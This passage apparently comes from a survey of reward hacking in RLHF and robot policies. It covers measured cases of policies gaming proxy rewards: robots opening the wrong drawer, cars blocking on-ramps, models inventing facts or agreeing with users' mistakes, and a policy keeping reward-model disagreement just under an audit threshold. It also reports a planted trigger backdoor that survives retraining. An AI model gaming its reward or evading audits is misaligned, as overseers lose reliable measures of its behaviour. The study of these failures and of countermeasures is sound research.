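The drawer results fit this rule. Before training, successes had an average Robometer score of 0.64, wrong drawers 0.61 and all trials together 0.32. A rough calculation that gives each trial the average score of its type and sets $\beta$ to 0.5 predicts that successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%. The measured results were 27% and 25%. The size of the changes depends on $\beta$, but both outcomes increase for any moderate value.

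Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection with these reward models made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Training a model with PPO also made it agree with mistakes more often overall. The questions had known correct answers, so the results do not depend on human raters.

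The bias can come from the comparisons themselves, but counting how often labellers prefer agreement is not enough to detect it. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when the Bradley–Terry formula fits the labels, whether agreeing answers score higher on average depends on the average log-odds that labellers prefer them. Suppose an agreeing answer has a 60% chance of beating each of nine corrections but only a 1% chance of beating a tenth. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, so they average about −0.09. Labellers usually prefer the agreeing answer, yet a reward model fitted to their choices scores the corrections higher on average.

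Luo and colleagues used the same rule to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. The untrained policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so a wrong stack usually took the place of a correct one. The relevant comparison was therefore between wrong and correct stacks, rather than between wrong stacks and all trials. Robometer scored wrong stacks higher than correct ones in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. Across both tasks, the rule matched the results in all nine sets of training runs, seven of which the researchers had predicted beforehand.

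They also tested the explanation by changing the reward. After each simulated trial, they returned every object the instruction did not mention to its original position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new ones. A robot could no longer earn a high score by opening the wrong drawer. Training on the new scores raised successes about as much as training on task completion did, and it hardly increased how often the robot opened the wrong drawer.

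When a fault is already growing, stronger optimisation can make average performance fall. Average scores matter most under a strong KL penalty, and the highest scores matter more as the penalty weakens. The robot's policy generates movements from random noise, and in one experiment Luo and colleagues trained only a selector that picked one of 24 fixed noise patterns. With one training algorithm, the selector settled on the highest-scoring patterns. Wrong-drawer errors then replaced successes, and the success rate fell in both runs. A fault that grows while the average still looks healthy can therefore be an early warning of ordinary over-optimisation.

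Someone has to name the fault before that warning can be used. The check by Luo and colleagues takes only 120 to 512 trials of the untrained policy, compared with 5,040 for a training run, but a person or a simulator has to label the wrong-object failures among them. The untrained policy also has to make the mistake often enough for someone to estimate the mistake's average score. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 14% of trials before training, which was often enough, but rarer faults may not be.

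## Bounds on the damage and tests of countermeasures

Rare faults are the hardest to find in advance, but best-of-N sampling automatically limits how often they affect the output. It can return a harmful output only if at least one of the N samples is harmful. If a single sample from the reference policy is harmful with probability $p$, the chance of this is $1-(1-p)^N$, which is never more than $Np$. For $p$ of one in a million and N = 1,000, the chance is just below one in a thousand. This bound holds even if the reward model gives the harmful outputs the highest scores.

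A *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, gives the same kind of guarantee. It ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability, and draws one output at random from what remains. Each remaining output becomes $1/q$ times as likely, so the probability of any event rises by at most that factor. The same limits apply to average harm, so if the reference policy causes harm $h$ on average, best-of-N causes at most $Nh$ and a quantiliser at most $h/q$.

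These limits require no assumption about the reward model's errors, but they restrict good outputs as much as bad ones. If the reference policy gives a brilliant answer once in a million attempts, the probability of that answer also stays below one in a thousand.

These bounds give little protection against common harms. If one output in 500 has a fault that the reward model overrates, the bound at N = 1,000 is 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The fault can reach 86% of answers. Even a tight bound can permit a lot of harm when a system produces many outputs. A service that answers a million prompts a day could go from one harmful answer a day to a thousand.

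The factor also multiplies over successive choices. An agent that picks the best of ten options at each of six steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to a million times as likely. Reinforcement learning has no fixed factor, because each update can build on the last.

### Why the measure of distance matters

Developers usually limit reinforcement learning by KL divergence, which restricts rare outputs much less than a factor of N does. Best-of-N with 1,000 samples has a KL divergence of at most 5.9 nats, but some other policies at that distance concentrate their change on one bad output. The chi-squared divergence is stricter:

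$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right]$$

It averages the probability ratio itself, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm. The table shows the highest probability each limit allows for an output whose reference probability is one in a million, with both divergences set to their values for best-of-1,000.

| Limit on the policy | Highest possible probability of the output |
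|---|---|
| No output more than 1,000 times as likely | 0.1% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 499 | 2.2% |
| KL divergence of 5.9 nats | 48% |

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the chi-squared divergence to bound how far a proxy can mislead. It defines hacking as a fall in true reward below that of the reference policy when the proxy correlates positively with the true reward. The correlation requirement excludes cases such as training a policy on the negative of the true reward, which nobody would call hacking.

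They call the reference policy the *base policy* and measure the correlation, $r$, over its behaviour. In their traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. Under ordinary driving, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times. A policy trained on average speed makes the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them never reach it.

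### The bound from correlation

Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be their changes from the base policy to the new one. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain is the standardised proxy minus $r$ times the standardised true reward, and it has variance $1-r^2$ under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most the square root of the product of its variance and $\chi^2$. The spurious part of the proxy gain is therefore at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and the rest must come from the true reward.

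For a quantiliser, $\chi^2$ is $1/q - 1$. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the bound gives the following guarantees, in standard deviations of true reward.

| Fraction kept | Guarantee at r = 0.8 | Guarantee at r = 0.95 | Actual gain at r = 0.8 if both rewards are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 1/10 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 1.40 |
| 1/100 | −4.13 | −0.46 | 2.13 |

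A negative entry means the policy might be worse than the base policy, and the last column shows how pessimistic the guarantee can be. Proxies with a high correlation allow more optimisation before the guarantee is lost, but even at a correlation of 0.95 it is lost by the top 1%.

No similar bound is possible using only the correlation and the KL divergence, for the same reason that a KL penalty fails under heavy tails. Suppose the proxy overrates one output in a million by 1,000 standard deviations and is otherwise correct. This error has a variance of about 1, so it is compatible with a sizeable correlation. A policy that produces the overrated output 1% of the time gains ten standard deviations of error, yet its KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. Its $\chi^2$ divergence is about 100, and the square root of that matches the error. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for $\chi^2$ over KL less formally,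 on the grounds that as an output becomes more likely, the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, while the $\chi^2$ penalty grows with the ratio itself.

The bound suggests training on the proxy minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda$ is the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. In the drain example, the reward model whose only error is to score the dangerous answer, D, at 4 has a correlation of 0.974 with the true reward, so $\lambda$ is 0.28. A policy that always gives the correct answer, C, gets 3 − 0.56 = 2.44 on the penalised objective, while one that always gives D gets 4 − 8.88 = −4.88. The bound also guarantees that always giving C raises the true reward by at least 1.28 points, and the actual rise is 1.81.

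This protection depends on knowing $r$. A developer might estimate it by having experts score 500 outputs from the reference policy. But the dangerous answer, which makes the penalty necessary, is so rare that there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 would contain it. In that case, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1, $\lambda$ would be zero, and training would lead to D.

It may also be impossible to use the bound to improve on the base policy. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy raises both rewards but the guarantee never rises above zero. A developer who relied on the guarantee would keep the base policy, leaving the true reward unchanged.

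### What the chi-squared penalty achieved

For an agent that acts over many steps, the divergence must compare visit counts, which cover both the situations the agent reaches and its choices in them. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated insulin controller whose proxy rewards low costs. Slightly reducing each dose hardly changes the controller's action probabilities, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that no penalty from a large family of divergences between action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared, can guarantee an improvement in general. For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, comparing visit counts is equivalent to comparing action probabilities.

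They tested the penalties in five environments with five runs each. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) in four of them.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
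| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Every policy trained without a penalty scored far below its base policy on the true reward, while every policy trained with the chi-squared penalty scored above it. The gain with the chi-squared penalty was 84% of the gain from training on the true reward in traffic and 86% for insulin, but only 11% for pandemic policy. With the KL penalty on actions, the pandemic policy scored about the same as its base policy, and the insulin policy scored slightly below its own.

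The language-model result is weaker evidence about which divergence is better, because the two penalties' results differ by 0.13 and the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. The true reward was itself a larger reward model's score, and the team did not train on it directly because they found that strong optimisation could game it too. The table gives each penalty's result at the strength with the highest true reward, and a developer could not identify that strength without measuring the true reward.

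### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, allow the true reward to be any function with correlation $r$ to the proxy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these functions. In the same standardised units, its gain under that worst function is

$$r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

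This guarantee is usually tighter than the earlier one. For the quantiliser that keeps the top half at $r = 0.8$, it is 0.28 standard deviations, up from 0.25. But both guarantees are positive exactly when $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The new formula therefore doesn't guarantee that any additional policy is better than the base policy, although maximising it can lead to a different policy.

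Liu and colleagues tested their method in the same five environments. It had the best worst-case reward and was competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is partly due to training the policies on the same quantity used to evaluate them. For the traffic and pandemic environments, they also drew 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several correlations. Their method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of these correlations. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features did best on rewards made of those features, but lost its advantage when the reward included features absent from training.

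Some of the improvement came from measuring $\chi^2$ better. For these agents, both teams train a second network to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's and use its output to estimate the probability ratio. The original method updated this network too rarely, so the policy still reached situations that the base policy never visits. Updating it more often made such visits much less common. Liu and colleagues say that there is still no principled way to choose $r$, and they searched for values, which ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

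Worst-case training can also be too cautious, which may be why it did worse than ordinary PPO on the benchmark of Wang and colleagues. In a small example from their theory, two answers have proxy scores of 1 and 0, and the errors in the two scores may total as much as 2. A policy that maximises the worst possible reward must give each answer half the time, which ignores the proxy's ranking. A policy that minimises the largest possible shortfall from the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 75% of the time.

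### Ensembles and constraints

A similarly cautious method is to train an ensemble of several reward models and use, for example, the lowest of their scores. An output that only one model overrates then gets no extra reward. If each of five models independently has a 10% chance of overrating a bad output, all five will overrate it in only 1 in 100,000 cases. But if the error comes from something the models share, the lowest score is as wrong as the others.

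Coste and colleagues (2024) reported that ensembles of reward models help mitigate over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. According to *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), ensemble members that share pretraining make correlated errors. In the language-model test by Liu and colleagues, the kind of ensemble that Eisenstein and colleagues studied raised the true reward only slightly above that of the base policy.

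Wang and colleagues trained a policy to maximize the lower of the scores from two reward models with different pretraining, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. This policy was worse than one trained on the Qwen-based model alone. The two reward models had different flaws, but neither could check facts. Policies trained on the Qwen-based model invented details about nonexistent books, laws and towns in at least 97% of tests. Policies trained on the Llama-based model didn't answer 67% to 98% of simple factual questions, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

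The same effort may be better put into improving a single reward model. Wang and colleagues found that after best-of-64 sampling, 42% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, compared with 17% for those trained on 80,000.

Constrained optimisation maximises the proxy while holding some other measure within a limit. Moskovitz and colleagues applied it to RLHF in 2024. In the example where the true reward is happiness plus beauty, maximising happiness while requiring beauty to be at least 3 gives a total of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. The total falls to 5.17 if the minimum is 1 and to 6 if it is 4. A good constraint removes nearly all of the loss, but someone has to measure beauty and know roughly how much to require. Laidlaw and colleagues also object that constraints move the difficulty from specifying a reward to specifying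 limits.

### Retraining between rounds

Collecting new comparisons after optimisation shows labellers the errors that optimisation has exploited. In the drain example, strong optimisation can make the dangerous answer common instead of rare. A labeller would then see the problem immediately, and the next reward model could correct it. Further training would then favour the next most overrated answer, if there is one.

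Wolf and colleagues studied such repeated rounds of retraining in 2025. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, though by less and less, and it persisted.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* applies the idea to hand-written rewards. In each round, people compare the behaviour of a policy trained on the current reward with that of a safe reference policy, and a network learns a correction to the reward from their choices. The training loss discourages changes where the written reward already agrees with those choices, and otherwise favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one. This suits proxies whose errors are mostly overratings, and the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, it starts from a written reward that is right about most behaviour, and a learned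 reward model may not be.

### Audits during training

Developers can also check outputs during training. Wang and colleagues call the standardised proxy score minus the standardised gold score *rent*, because it is reward that the policy has not earned. They audited each training output with probability $p$. If an output was audited, they replaced its proxy score with its gold score and subtracted a fine of $F$ times any rent above a tolerance.

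Suppose an output has a proxy score of 2.0 and a gold score of 0.5, and the tolerance is 1.0. Its rent is 1.5, which exceeds the tolerance by 0.5. With $F = 5$, an audit reduces its reward from 2.0 to −2.0. With $F = 50$, the audit reduces it to −24.5. The expected fine is 0.5 whether the policy faces the first fine 20% of the time or the second 2% of the time.

The policy had 1.7 billion parameters and trained for 600 steps. The gold score was the average of two reward models with 8 billion parameters each. Since audits put that score into the training reward, separate models served as judges. They compared each final policy's answers to 300 prompts with the answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning.

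| Condition | Runs | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 3 | 0.666 |
| 2% audited, fine 50 | 3 | 0.672 |
| 5% audited, no fine | 3 | 0.680 |
| 5% audited, fine 20 | 3 | 0.708 |
| 20% audited, fine 5 | 3 | 0.714 |
| Targeted audits, fine 20 | 3 | 0.731 |
| Length penalty | 2 | 0.604 |
| Lower of two reward models | 2 | 0.614 |

Frequent mild audits did better than rare severe ones when the expected fine was the same. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise, because a few outputs dominate the update after a rare, enormous fine. The team had tuned the length penalty in runs of 150 steps to keep answers at their original length, but over 600 steps it shortened them from about 218 tokens to 152.

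The targeted audits checked outputs on which two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed threshold. These audits won the most comparisons, but their lead over random audits of 5% of outputs could be due to chance. They also covered more outputs than planned, reaching 8.2%, because disagreement grew during training. There was weak evidence that the policy had learned to keep disagreement on some outputs just below the threshold.

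This experiment could not show whether audits remove a downturn, because there was hardly any. Without audits, the gold score levelled off and fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak, which the team attributes to the KL penalty. The audits did improve the quality of the final policy.

Human auditors would have to make about 15,000 judgements to audit 5% of this run, nearly a quarter of the number of comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released for their whole project. The auditors would also have to score each output on the reward model's scale, which is harder than choosing the better of two outputs.

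### Forecasting the effect of an edit

Developers can also edit the reward model, for example by penalising headers and lists, but they normally learn whether an edit works only after an expensive training run. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict the effect from samples of the current policy. For each prompt, they score about 16 answers with the old and new reward models, then calculate the covariance between a feature, such as the number of headers, and the change in score. The feature should become more common if the covariance is positive and rarer if it is negative. This is the first-order form of the rule that Shapira and colleagues used for sycophancy.

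They tested it on the same kind of policy as the audit experiment. Eight edits raised or lowered the scores for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth reward model, the control, went through the same retraining with its scores unchanged. Starting from six policies, they made 54 training runs of 200 steps and fixed every forecast beforehand.

The team excluded two of the eight edits, under a rule set in advance, because they made many answers hit the length limit. For the other six, the covariance forecast predicted the same direction across starting policies for 20 changes, and all 20 predictions were correct. It accounted for 82% of the variation in headers, list markers and length. A forecast based on how much deleting a feature lowers the score accounted for only 50% and missed nearly all the change in length. For three complete replacements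 of the reward model, the covariance forecast accounted for 66% of the variation.

Forecasts of quality were accurate only early in training. Over steps 20 to 30, the predicted order of the six edits by their effect on rent had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual order. By steps 160 to 200, the order had nearly reversed, with a correlation of −0.77. A developer who tried each edit in a 30-step pilot run would have been misled in the same way. The reversal seems to come from edits that lowered the score for headers, because the policy moved especially far from its starting point after those edits. The three replacements kept their predicted order throughout. All three lowered rent and raised the gold score early in training, even though the answers also became longer and more heavily formatted.

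### Which assumptions the measures break

| Measure | Assumption it breaks or weakens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N or a quantiliser | Optimisation is unlimited | Rare good outputs stay rare |
| Chi-squared penalty | Optimisation is unlimited | Little gain where good behaviour is far from the base policy; needs an estimate of $r$ |
| Worst-case training | The policy relies on one exact proxy | Can end below ordinary PPO |
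| Ensemble | The proxy is imperfect, but only for errors that its members do not share | Several reward models; lower quality in one test |
| Constraints | The proxy omits something that matters | Someone must measure it and set the limit |
| Retraining | The proxy stays fixed | New comparisons in every round |
| Audits | Nobody monitors the true reward | Thousands of reliable scores per run |
| Forecasting edits | None directly; it makes a changed proxy cheaper to test | Very little, but forecasts of quality may soon expire |

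Early stopping and a KL budget based on the amount of data also limit optimisation, and they too give up some of the possible gain.

Checking outputs for common faults can complement limits that work only on rare ones. If a fault affects at least one in 500 outputs from the reference policy, a sample of 1,500 will include an example with a probability of at least 95%. Best-of-10 sampling can raise any rarer fault to at most 2% of answers. A developer who checks such a sample and corrects the faults before using best-of-10 therefore has some protection against both kinds, provided that the people checking can recognise the faults. After a long reinforcement learning run, the protection against rare faults is missing, because nothing caps how much more common they can become.

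## Whether proxy gaming grows with capability

Many of the theorems describe an optimiser that finds the proxy's maximum. Real training usually stops short of it, but a more capable system might come closer. If so, proxy gaming that is mild today could become serious as systems improve.

"Capability" here can mean the number of parameters in the policy, the number in the reward model, or how hard training optimises, which increases with more steps, more samples or a weaker KL penalty. A larger policy may find flaws in the reward model that a smaller one misses, but a larger reward model may have fewer flaws.

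### Larger policies and hand-written rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in four simulated tasks. The policies controlled autonomous cars in traffic, set social-distancing rules in a pandemic, dosed insulin for a diabetic patient or played the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine proxies by hand, each with a deliberate flaw, and used no learned reward models. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some used a related measure in place of the goal, such as average speed instead of journey time, and one measured traffic only near a junction.

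For each proxy, they trained policy networks whose parameter counts differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned a lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop was abrupt because the policy switched to a different behaviour at some size. When the proxy was average speed, for example, small networks let cars merge onto the motorway, and only larger ones blocked the on-ramp, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator. A developer who had tested only the small networks would have had little warning of this change.

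The count of five depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The true reward was the expected cost, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. One visit therefore costs as much as about 4,200 units, and the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. The result counts as a failure, though plenty of patients would prefer the treatment.

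In one Riverraid case, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points for passing checkpoints, so the proxy and the true reward rose together.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. Finer control of the cars lowered the true reward, and more testing for infections in the pandemic lowered it slightly. With another Riverraid proxy, which undervalued smooth flying, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, though this proxy is not among the five cases where true reward fell with network size. Network size and training length can therefore have different effects even with the same proxy.

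The proxy and the true reward correlated negatively in only one of the four cases examined, the merging example, so measuring the correlation could have revealed the problem there. True reward also fell in cases where the correlation was clearly positive. The team tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60% on at least one of five tests, where guessing would score 50%.

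Later work is more reassuring. Gao and colleagues found that the performance of language-model policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty prevented a net loss in traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. Pan and colleagues' networks were also tiny compared with language models, and one of the trusted policies had a single layer of four hidden units. Some of the abrupt transitions they found may mark the size at which a network can first represent the exploit, and a language model with a billion parameters has probably long passed that size.

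### Larger judges

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) varied all three scales in one setup. Its reward models are language models that read two stories written for the same prompt and pick the better one. "Answer-Only" judges give the verdict immediately, while "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning first. A judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, served as the gold reward model, and its verdicts were used to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote pairs of stories and were then trained with DPO to favour the stories a smaller judge preferred. The DPO was online, so the judge kept scoring the policy's newest stories.

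The results are Elo ratings, on which a 100-point lead means the gold judge prefers the higher-rated policy's story about 64% of the time. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the highest gold rating was 1488 under an Answer-Only judge of the same size, 1549 under one with 8 billion parameters and 1719 under one with 14 billion. Enlarging a judge can therefore help even when it is already bigger than the policy. The gain was less regular for Thinking judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

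A more accurate judge did not always train a better policy. At every size, Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than Answer-Only judges did, but policies trained with Answer-Only judges reached the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference. In a separate test, a Thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

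Larger policies reached higher gold ratings under a 4-billion-parameter Answer-Only judge. Under a Thinking judge of that size, the largest policy's gold rating peaked highest but also began to fall first, after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from its own judge kept rising while its gold rating fell by 301 points. With a gap that large, the gold judge would pick the earlier policy's story about 85% of the time.

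This suggests that larger policies can over-optimise sooner, but it does not contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal KL divergence. A larger policy may over-optimise sooner only because it moves further with each step. The KL records in the newer study are too heavily processed to show whether it does.

Weakening the KL penalty generally helped, though not at every step. Reducing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1122, so the strongest penalty prevented most of the available gain. None of the penalties tested was weak enough to do harm.

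All of these results rely on the gold judge's assessment of quality, and no people rated the stories. In one of the matched settings, 94% of the stories from the Answer-Only policy at its peak began with the same line. Anyone reading several of them would notice, but the gold judge is shown only two stories at a time. A different judge with 235 billion parameters preferred the Answer-Only policies' stories to the Thinking policies' in only 42 of 80 comparisons, so the Answer-Only advantage may be largely specific to the gold judge.

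| Scale | Direction of the evidence | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Policy size | Mixed. True reward fell for five of nine hand-written proxies. With learned reward models, larger policies did as well or better at their peak, but declined sooner under Thinking judges | Small control networks; language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters |
| Reward model size | Larger is usually better | 3 million to 3 billion parameters in the work of Gao and colleagues; 0.6 to 14 billion in that of Raychev and colleagues |
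| Amount of optimisation | True reward often rises and then falls, and the peak depends on the proxy and the method | Up to 60,000 samples for best-of-N; about 460 steps of online DPO |

Rafailov and colleagues found that the largest model over-optimised least under DPO. This result does not fit in any single row of the table, because a larger model in DPO is both a larger policy and a larger implicit reward model.

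### Why the evaluator's progress matters

In Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, whether the same increase in optimisation helps or harms can depend on the reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, as before, a policy that moves to a KL of 225 ends 1.2 below its starting point. If a better reward model reduces $\beta$ to 0.3, the same policy at the same KL ends 2.8 above it.

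Developers can enlarge both the policy and the judge, and in the creative-writing experiments enlarging either one usually helped. In a curve fitted to 16 runs, each doubling of policy size went with 176 more Elo points under Answer-Only judges, and each doubling of judge size with 136. These figures only summarise the runs, and each combination of sizes was run once. The better way to divide parameters between the two models also depended on the type of judge. With 12 billion parameters in total, an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge beat the reverse under Answer-Only judging (1645 to 1513, averaged over each run's five best checkpoints). Under Thinking judges, the pairing with the larger judge won by 1488 to 1402.

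A fixed evaluator can also become less useful as a policy improves, even if the policy does not exploit it. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, trained a language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An answer succeeded if it was correct and in the required format. Before training, 30% of single answers succeeded, and using the system's own scorer to pick the best of 16 raised this to 73%. After training, the figures were 65% and 67%. The policy and scorer together therefore did worse than before, even though the 16 answers included a successful one more often. The scorer was no longer much use for separating the remaining failures from the successes.

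### When a good checker looks bad

Developers who want evaluators to keep up must first be able to tell when one is falling behind. Cieślak and Łubiński show that a natural way of checking this gives misleading results as the policy improves. Suppose a checker is responsible only for format, and developers test it by measuring how often it scores a successful answer above a failed one, counting ties as half. If $q$ is the share of failures whose format is already right, a *perfect* format checker scores

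$$1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

because it ranks every success above the badly formatted failures and ties with the others. Before training, 16 in 100 failures had the right format, so a perfect checker would score 0.92. Afterwards it was 96 in 100, and a perfect checker would score 0.52, barely above chance.

The real checker's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The checker still separated correctly formatted answers from the few badly formatted ones almost perfectly, so the fall came almost entirely from the change in the mix of failures. With so few format failures left, the overall score doesn't show how well the checker handles them.

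The audit can even give a worse checker a higher score, so a developer who trusted the scores would replace the better one. In another task, a perfect feasibility checker scored 0.515 and an imperfect learned one scored 0.532, because the learned one had picked up a little information about the other requirement.

Retraining on the new policy's outputs may then harm the checker, since they contain few examples of the fault it is supposed to catch. In experiments with electrocardiogram data, Cieślak and Łubiński found that such retraining could make a checker worse on outputs from other systems and let more violations through. Keeping examples of the old failures in the data prevented this. Developers who retrain between rounds to counter over-optimisation therefore need to include old failures as well as new ones.

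These results concern setups in which each requirement has its own checker, but every checker is tested against overall success. A developer who tests the format checker directly on format avoids the problem.

### The cost of correcting larger models

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how much training it takes to correct known faults in models of different sizes. The hypothesis is that the cost of bringing a fault below a fixed rate follows a power law,

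$$B(N) = aN^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\alpha$ is unrelated to the coefficient in Gao and colleagues' formulas. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, a model ten times as large costs four times as much to correct. Pretraining it on the same amount of text costs ten times as much, so the correction takes a smaller share of the budget.

Canale registered the analysis and a decision rule before seeing the results. Under the rule, scaling "helps" if the whole confidence interval for $\alpha$ is below 0.9, and correction accumulates "debt" if the whole interval is above 1.1. An interval between those limits means correction keeps pace, and one that crosses either limit is inconclusive. Canale did not predict which outcome each fault would produce, so the results could not prove a forecast wrong.

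The first study reanalysed public data on text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained to withstand deliberately misleading inputs. The exponent was 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so scaling helped. However, the smaller models had more rounds of training, which may have inflated their costs.

In the second study, Canale corrected Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters using the same recipe at every size.

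| Fault | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Exponent (interval used for the verdict) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% to 12% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | Between 37% and 48% at all sizes | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | Scaling helps |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 61% to 96% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Undetermined |

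Larger models agreed with users far more often, but in two additional runs with the largest model, only 128 to 256 examples were needed to correct this tendency. A fault can therefore become more common without becoming much harder to remove.

The power law fit poorly. The resources needed rose faster at the larger sizes, and exploratory estimates put the exponents for false answers and risky dispositions close to 1 at 72 billion parameters, with wide intervals. Both conclusions therefore describe the tested range as a whole and are a poor basis for predicting the resources needed for larger models. The result for false answers was also inconclusive when the goal was to halve each model's own error rate instead of reaching 10%. Both conclusions held in a replication on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, but the one for dispositions depended on the smallest model.

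Canale also planted a hidden behaviour, set off by a trigger in the prompt, in models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. When the trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. When the trainer did not know the trigger, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes.

None of these experiments measures proxy gaming, because none trained a policy against a learned reward model. Canale's simulated example uses an above-average exponent for reward hacking, but that value is an illustrative assumption. The measurements are relevant to the fifth step of the argument for failure, that nobody notices and corrects the harm in time. They suggest that correcting a fault takes manageable effort at these sizes once someone has identified it, but they do not include the effort needed to find it.

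## What deployed systems show

When OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in 2022, raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training, as Wang and colleagues recall in their paper on robust regret. For these raters, preference training mattered more than a roughly 135-fold increase in parameters. Because people made the judgements, the gain was not just a higher score from the reward model. If the raters' preferences were even roughly close to the true reward, the result rules out the simplest reading of the theorems, that optimising a learned proxy always makes a system worse.

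Systems trained this way are widely used. In the spring of 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But popularity is itself a proxy for whether the training helps users. People also choose a chatbot because it is free, familiar or built into an app they already have, and they never get to compare it with a version that had no preference training. They may even enjoy answers that do them no good.

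### Seven gains in eight releases

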